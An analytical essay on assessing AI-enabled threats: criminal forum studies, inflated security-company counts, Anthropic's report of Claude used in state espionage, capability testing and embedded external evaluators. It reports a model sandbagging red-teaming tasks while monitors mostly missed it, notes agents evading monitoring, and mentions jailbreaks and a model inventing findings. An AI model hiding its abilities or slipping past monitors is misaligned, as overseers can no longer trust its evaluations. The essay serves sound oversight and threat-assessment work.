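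The results on quality are out of date. Most of the services ran on models from 2023 or earlier, and by 2026 leading models could write working exploits for recently fixed flaws. The finding that criminals mostly repackage other companies' AI has held up better. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes many later products as short-lived services that resell access to mainstream models.

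### What criminals did with AI up to mid-2026

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users, who had been excited about products like WormGPT in 2023, discussed them less after early 2024. Most turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, but by the end of 2024 they were complaining that a jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week. People who said they had developed one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

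In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) also found that criminals were more interested in legal AI products than in criminal ones. They worked with Flare, a company whose collection includes some invitation-only forums, and analysed 163 conversations from January to July 2025 among 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Legal AI products came up in 61 conversations, led by ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude. Criminal AI products came up in 50, but 21 of the 27 products appeared only once or twice.

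Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. They found more promising ideas for fraud than for malware, including assistants that would suggest persuasive arguments to call-centre scammers during calls. Some forum users worried that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police, or that the makers of criminal AI tools would steal from their own customers.

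Hughes and colleagues compared their evidence with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, AI agents let one person run an operation that used to take a gang. In "vibercrime", which was closer to the evidence, criminals use AI for coding and basic administration, but their businesses stay much the same.

One reason is that beginners could already buy ready-made attack programs or get them free. They also needed some expertise to correct the code an AI wrote. People who could already program found that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software.

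AI made more difference to businesses that were already largely automated and earned little from each victim or web page, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. It also hurt some of them. Owners of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

From January 2026, forum users began adopting Claude for everyday coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers did. Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July and found 77,395 more threads in seven months, about four times the earlier monthly rate, though wider collection could explain some of the increase. The researchers still found no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results,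 and more scammers pretended to resell access to Claude.

*AI in the underground*, a June analysis by the security company Sophos, found a similar mixture of curiosity and doubt, but it also described several developments that became important later. Since January, more forum users had been offering to hire or work with AI specialists. Others were selling cheap access to leading models, and one was promoting a free AI security-testing tool that could run on a criminal's own computer. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that the obstacles to criminal use were starting to fall, partly because hackers were getting more comfortable using AI in their existing work.

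### The rise in autumn 2026

On 27 August the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, published *Beyond the Hype*, a sceptical commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl. It argues that changes in cybercrime come mainly from new business models, and that criminals rarely innovate while their existing methods are making money. Ransomware grew in the late 2010s because gangs began targeting organisations that could afford large ransoms, divided the work among specialists and took payment in cryptocurrency. Much of the technology they used was nearly a decade old.

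Lyne and MacColl also doubted that finding more software flaws would lead to many more ransomware victims, because gangs already had access to plenty of flaws. When the Cl0p gang used one flaw to take data from more than a thousand organisations, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims. One recent ransomware operation used an AI agent, but a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised the attack.

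On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of software fixes. But on 24 November, the NCSC announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which had begun in September. Martin reported that the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

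Figures from Japan support this. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not separate those from the rest. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports. The figures are therefore strong evidence that more organisations were reporting intrusions, but weaker evidence of how many extra attacks AI had caused.

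The autumn rise does not contradict the forum studies' findings, because their data ended in July or earlier. It also fits RUSI's view that AI had not reinvented cybercrime, because the attackers used well-known weaknesses and, according to the NCSC, their tools gave them no new capability.

RUSI's prediction has held up less well. RUSI considered widespread adoption of AI agents unlikely unless existing methods became much less profitable. But criminals whose methods still work can earn more by running them more cheaply, and the NCSC said AI was reducing attackers' costs. This fits RUSI's broader principle that criminals innovate when it raises their profits. The prediction may still prove right for ransomware gangs, since the NCSC's warning covered attackers more generally.

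The rise also exposed a weakness in using forums to infer how widely criminals use AI. Hughes and colleagues had found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal operations, and expected that widespread use would have created a market in tools or guides. However, attackers could get free software made for security testing without a criminal market. Sophos had already seen someone promoting one such tool, but the post was one of many about AI, and a reader in June could not have known which posts would matter.

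### Sellers, scammers and people who keep quiet

Lin and colleagues paid for ten criminal AI tools and received seven working samples. The other three never arrived. Users of underground forums also reported paying for WormGPT and FraudGPT and receiving nothing. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the market consists of criminals cheating each other.

In 2009 two Microsoft researchers, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, explained why low prices in open criminal markets should make people suspicious. In their paper *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, they asked why anyone would sell stolen bank or card details for a tiny fraction of the money supposedly in the accounts. Either the money was very hard to get out or the seller was lying. Cheats also reduce what honest sellers can charge, because buyers offer less when they expect to be cheated some of the time.

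Suppose a working AI tool is worth $200 a month to a buyer, and three of the ten sellers deliver nothing. A buyer who cannot tell the cheats from the honest sellers should pay at most $140. If three of the seven honest sellers can earn more than that by using their tools themselves, they will leave the market. That would leave three cheats among seven sellers, so buyers should pay no more than about $114, which may drive out more honest sellers.

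Herley and Florêncio concluded that capable criminals would avoid this tax by working with trusted partners, leaving the open market to newcomers and cheats. Adding up the advertised value of everything on sale would then greatly exaggerate the size of the criminal economy, and the most successful groups would hardly appear in the data.

The argument applies less well to AI tools than to stolen cards. A bank password is worth little once somebody has emptied the account, but a person can use software and also sell copies of it. A low price alone therefore doesn't show that an AI tool is useless. A low price is more suspicious if the seller claims to have a secret way past a bank's identity checks, because the bank will probably close the gap once many criminals use it. Forums also have reviews and dispute procedures, which make cheating harder. Sophos describes a seller of an AI hacking tool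 who had faced several complaints, all apparently resolved.

Even honest sellers exaggerate. Sophos found one seller advertising a new version of an established hacking tool that could connect to Claude, and judged that such additions mainly made existing work more convenient. Another person posted about AI-assisted malware in almost the same words somebody else had used on X the day before. Sophos had not checked what any of these products could do.

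Skilled criminals have good reasons to publish selectively. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum users may discuss what everyone already knows and keep their most valuable methods to themselves, to stay ahead of competitors and avoid the police. One user quoted by Hughes and colleagues similarly said that the few people who succeed do not want attention, while some of those who fail set themselves up as experts. State hackers have even less reason to ask for help on a public forum.

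Some of the people posting on forums are undercover analysts working for police or security companies, who have to post regularly to be believed. Dupont and colleagues could not tell how many of their 1,661 contributors were undercover. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, notes that the most vocal supporters and opponents of AI have led the discussion, so the average opinion on a forum may not be typical even of its members.

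Scammers and boastful sellers make AI crime look more common and more effective than it is, while the silence of skilled groups hides some of the most dangerous uses. An assessor could easily overestimate beginners' use of AI and underestimate experts' use of it.

### Counting mentions of AI

Security companies often publish very large or fast-growing counts of criminals' discussions of AI. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, which specialises in ransomware, searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets for posts about AI-powered tools. It found 38 in December and 1,486 in February, a 39-fold increase from a very small starting number. Halcyon also found that sellers used automated accounts to distribute their products. A single account posting 50 advertisements a day would produce 1,400 posts in 28 days.

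Flashpoint, another company that monitors criminals' communications, has reported 22 million discussions of AI and illicit activity. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) states that the company produced its counts for the first half of 2026 by running language-processing software on more than 3.9 petabytes of forum posts and closed chats. If the company searches the same channels in the same way each month, a rising count is good evidence that criminals are talking about AI more. It is very little evidence of how many attacks occur, because the software can count an advertisement a hundred times if it appears in a hundred channels, and an intrusion that nobody discusses is not counted.

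The researchers who checked their search results discarded most of them, as did Sophos when it reviewed a year of its own incident cases.

| Source | What the search or label first produced | What was left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 13,353 market listings | 25 advertisements for criminal AI services | 0.2% |
| Dupont and colleagues | 12,707 forum threads | 163 relevant conversations | 1.3% |
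| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 forum threads | 2,603 threads an AI model linked to vibe coding or hacking | 2.7% |
| Sophos | 86 incidents labelled as involving AI | 34 confirmed incidents | 40% |

The table gives some idea of how many irrelevant discussions a raw count can include. If 1.3% of Flashpoint's 22 million discussions were relevant to a particular question, more than 280,000 would remain, and those would still be conversations rather than attacks. The shares in the table are not error rates, however. Dupont and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out threads about making sexual images, many of which described real abuse.

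Even a confirmed incident may not involve an attacker using AI. In nearly all of the 34 cases that Sophos confirmed, the attackers exploited the popularity of AI by making fake versions of AI websites or programs to trick people into installing malware, which they could do without using AI themselves.

News coverage can also inflate the counts. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users often discussed deepfake fraud because they had read about it in the press. Dupont and colleagues quote people looking for a criminal chatbot they had seen in the news and wondering whether it existed. If a company counts such posts and journalists report the total, the articles may prompt more posts and raise the next count.

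### Whom commercial reports leave out

Security companies see attacks that outsiders cannot, but they also sell protection against them. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives companies an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. However, Sophos (2026), drawing on its casework and data from over 625,000 customer organisations, found that AI was speeding up familiar attacks but saw limited evidence of entirely new kinds. Its review of the 86 incidents also made AI look less threatening than the original labels had. Its conclusion that existing defences can deal with fake AI software may well be true, although it suits a company that sells those defences.

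Commercial interests can also affect which victims appear in the record. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared reports from security companies with those of independent research centres in *A Tale of Two Cybers*. They found that the companies neglected attacks on civil society, such as human rights groups and activists. These victims usually cannot afford expensive protection, and a report about a government or a large company is better advertising.

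Because of this, an AI threat assessment could miss the people whom cheaper attacks endanger most. For example, AI might make it affordable to send convincing, personal phishing messages to thousands of exiled activists. A company whose customers are mostly banks might see no change, and an assessor relying on its reports would conclude that AI had made little difference.

The second distortion was an exaggerated claim in a working paper that MIT's Sloan School of Management published in 2025. The paper, by MIT Sloan researchers and employees of the security company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80% of them to attackers who used AI. Dupont and colleagues describe the claim as hyperbolic and say that experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. One critic, Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost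 every major ransomware group as using AI. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper.

Counting attacks by group would be misleading even if all the groups had used AI. If a gang used a chatbot to translate one ransom note and then carried out 200 attacks by its usual methods, all 200 would count as attacks by an AI user. To estimate how much AI mattered, researchers would need to know what it did in each attack and whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

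### Using this evidence in an assessment

Forum studies are most useful for estimating the means available to ordinary criminals. They report prices, product preferences and practical obstacles that a laboratory test can miss. Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory experiments with jailbroken models a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because an attack can work in a well-equipped laboratory without being worth a criminal's time. An assessor who has read mostly about successful experiments should therefore lower their estimate of how quickly criminals will adopt the attacks.

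Prices can also provide indirect evidence about defences. In 2023 one forum user charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real person. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see how well AI companies' safeguards are working, since few people would pay for something a free chatbot would make for them. A rising price could mean that the safeguards had improved or that demand had grown.

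The studies are much less useful for judging the most capable attackers. If forum users never mention a powerful method, it may not exist, or a state or a private gang may be keeping it secret. Researchers also cannot work out from posts how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did. To estimate either, an assessor needs evidence from victims, investigators or AI companies that can see how customers misuse their models.

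Timing is another limitation. Dupont and colleagues' data ended in July 2025, and their paper appeared the following February. By then many forum users had started using Claude for everyday coding. Dupont told Help Net Security that defenders could get earlier warning by continuously monitoring how many underground sales listings make claims about AI. But this would mainly track what sellers think will attract customers, and it could miss a free tool like those behind the attacks that autumn.

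## What red-team and misuse reports reveal

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, but researchers who read criminal forums cannot. When a company catches somebody using its model for an attack, it may describe the case in a misuse report. Companies and government institutes also publish red-team results, which show what testers could get a model to do. Both contain evidence that outsiders could not collect, but the company often decides how much of it to publish.

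| | Red-team results | Misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| What they describe | What a model did in a test | What a company caught people doing |
| Who selects the cases | The testers, within the access the developer allows | The company |
| What they usually leave out | Test questions, the model's answers and many failed attempts | Misuse nobody noticed, victims' names and most of the logs |
| Is there a denominator? | Often, such as the number of tasks | Rarely |

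A number of cases means little without a total. Readers can calculate a success rate if a model completes eight out of 21 tasks, but if a company describes ten groups of attackers, they cannot tell whether it caught ten out of 12 or ten out of 1,000.

### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into networks and steal data. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four, the success rate was about 13%.

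Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It based this on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as using stolen passwords, taking data, and moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

Claude's share of the work depends on how work is measured. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of taking data from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between 86% and 99% of the time spent on these stages, but it made almost none of the decisions to go on to the next stage.

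Including the attackers' preparation would also lower the figure. Suppose Claude worked for 300 hours while people supervised it for 40, so that Claude's share of the work was 88%. If programmers had first spent 400 hours building the software that directed Claude, its share would be 41%. The attackers did build software of this kind, but Anthropic does not say how long it took.

Anthropic also argued that the speed, at times several requests a second, proved that the model was working autonomously. The speed is good evidence that software was running the operation, not a person typing. But it does not show how much of the success came from Claude and how much from the attackers' own software or the standard security tools it controlled. Anthropic first reported the speed as thousands of requests per second and corrected this the day after publication.

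The account does include some failures. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What security researchers said was missing

Anthropic published a diagram of the operation, an account of its six phases and a general description of the tools, most of which were freely available. It did not publish any indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can search for in their own records, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files.

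Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, told CyberScoop that the report had no such indicators and described only off-the-shelf techniques. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs.

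Indicators such as network addresses might let another company confirm that the group had been in its network, but they cannot show whether a person or an AI chose the next command. Logs of the attackers' sessions with Claude could show that, but they would also contain victims' data and a record of the attack that others could reuse. Anthropic could let a trusted outsider read the logs and publish a breakdown of what the people and the AI each did.

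SC Media noted that the security community usually also looks for third-party validation and statements from government agencies, which can take time. Anthropic said it had shared information with affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have been able to check more of the story than the public could.

The marketing charge is only partly convincing. The case does advertise Claude's abilities, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders need AI too. But the company also admitted that spies had used its product to get into government agencies and that the product had made things up, which an advertisement would probably have left out.

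The case is good evidence that in 2025 a well-resourced group could have a commercial model run large parts of an intrusion with occasional supervision. Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, and that attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways. It had no direct evidence for either claim, because the group it had caught was professional and it could see only how people used Claude. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026, which involved cheap AI tools, gave these claims some support.

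### Counting the cases that companies catch

Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and related reports, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, compared with one for the espionage report. The difference does not measure growth, because the espionage report covered a single case.

Even counts from similar reports would be a poor measure of growth in misuse. Suppose 100 groups misuse a model and the company catches 20 of them. If better detection lets it catch 40 the next year, the count doubles even though misuse has not increased. If the detection rate stays the same but half of the groups switch to a model they can run themselves, the count falls to 10 even though all 100 groups are still misusing AI.

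OpenAI's counts also exclude any networks the company failed to notice. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

People who use downloadable models do not appear in these counts, because they can run the model on their own computers, where its developer never sees their requests and has no account to ban. This gap is serious because the NCSC linked the autumn rise partly to cheap open models. If criminals buy resold access to a closed model, its developer can see their requests, but several criminals may look like one customer.

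Google can fill a little of this gap because it also investigates malware and break-ins. In November 2025 its threat intelligence group reported that Russian state hackers had used malware that queried the open Chinese model Qwen for commands to run. Investigators could discover this from the malware itself, without records of Qwen's users. But if a fraudster uses a downloaded model to write a phishing email, the email may contain no sign of it.

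### What capability tests measure

Developers cannot watch what people do with a downloaded model, but they can test it before release. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become in areas such as biology and hacking if somebody retrained it for harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors reviewed this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do so. OpenAI changed parts of the process in response to their suggestions and explained why it rejected others. The assessors could judge whether the test was sensible, but they depended on OpenAI to run it.

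OpenAI has also let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try its models with and without safeguards. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and 5 with them. The first result better indicates what someone who stole the model could do, while the second is closer to what an ordinary customer could do. Readers may overestimate the immediate threat if the developer publishes only the first result, and may not realise how much depends on the safeguards if it publishes only the second.

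OpenAI asked biology experts to test some models with their own scenarios and judge how much each model would help a novice. Experts know which steps are difficult, but their forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were before the laboratory trial with novices.

### When tests understate ability

Testers may stop too early. The run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw was one of about a thousand. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, a tester who stopped after 50 runs would have had about a 5% chance of finding the flaw, while an attacker who did a thousand runs would have had a 63% chance.

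A test can also be too easy. Two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range, so the range cannot show whether they could handle a much harder network.

A model may also deliberately underperform or hide its abilities when it detects a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's model had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

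A model that holds back during testing could distort a threat assessment in two ways. If the test measures its own hacking ability, its score will be too low. If a developer has it attack another system's safeguards, those safeguards will look stronger than they are. Both errors make the threat seem smaller, and repeating the test will not help if the model holds back every time.

It is unclear how far this behaviour affects published scores. A model that puts little effort into research tasks might not hide its abilities in formal evaluations. OpenAI has let some outside testers read a model's written reasoning, partly so that they can look for sandbagging, which readers cannot detect from the final score alone.

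### When tests overstate the threat

A model may do well in a test because nobody is trying to stop it. When the AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview, it cautioned that the hacking ranges it used had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

Defenders can greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and a model can complete all of them in a test with nobody watching. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the model will finish about 21% of the time. An assessor who applied the test result to a bank with such defenders would overestimate the attack's chance of success nearly fivefold. The same result might be fairly accurate for a small charity with nobody watching its network.

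The espionage case provides a rough comparison with attacks on real targets. Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a handful of about 30 organisations, although professionals directed the attack. However, they used a model from 2025, and Anthropic may not have been able to confirm every intrusion.

### Who can check the private evidence

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need to see more than the finished model. Some dangers, it says, arise while a company is still developing a model and already using it internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A test just before release can miss both kinds of danger.

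Giving evaluators more access does not help the public much if the company controls what they publish. Contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. The terms also treated the output of unreleased models as confidential, including unreleased versions of a model, so a tester's findings about an early version could stay confidential after a later version came out. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Several testers did publish reports, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had blocked other reports.

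Two arrangements in autumn 2026 gave evaluators stronger rights. Under one of them, Anthropic began in October to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

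In November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The organisations' access and publication rights vary.

| Evaluator | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 terms | The whole publication | Only what OpenAI approves |
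| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether important findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

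According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay, as in coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, would leave the public record only slightly out of date, while a permanent redaction would leave a gap in it.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI staff could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo plans two public reports. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

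Transluce's pilot is shorter and more restricted. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Much as with tiered access in biology, everyone else will have to rely on the few people who can see the evidence.

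OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise but welcomes the projects and considers the evaluators credible.

### Conclusions without the evidence

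Redaction can leave readers with a report's conclusions but without much of the evidence behind them. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, although it was not about attacks. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

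Redaction prevents readers from interpreting the evidence for themselves. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. An outsider with different expertise might have reached a different conclusion.

But an evaluator who has seen both versions of a report can still tell the public something useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly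 two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the evidence is private, readers cannot use it to judge a newer model or apply a different threshold.

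Readers should trust such a conclusion less when the evaluator is less willing to criticise the company. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is high. The evaluator calls the risk low 95% of the time when it is low, and 30% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the reader's estimate to about 7%. If the evaluator would call a high risk low 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the rating.

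METR is willing to criticise companies publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and in October reported several ways an agent could avoid detection.

Evaluators still depend on companies for access. METR is funded by donations, but companies give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. Even an unpaid evaluator may have a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves the incentive to preserve access.

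### Threats that neither kind of report covers

Some attackers use models that no outside tester has seen and no AI company monitors. A government may train a model in secret, or a criminal group may adapt an open model for fraud. OpenAI tested gpt-oss to estimate what an attacker could achieve by retraining it, but attackers may later have better methods or more computing power.

Many specialised biological tools are also missing from both kinds of report. Few of these tools have any safeguards, so probably few of their developers run red teams or investigate how people use them. Someone who used one to design a toxin would probably not appear in any AI company's misuse report.

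Attacks that use several tools are also hard to see. A company can investigate what a customer did with its own model, but not what the same person did with a competitor's model or one running on their own computer. Red teams usually test one model at a time, so they may not discover what an attacker could achieve by combining several.
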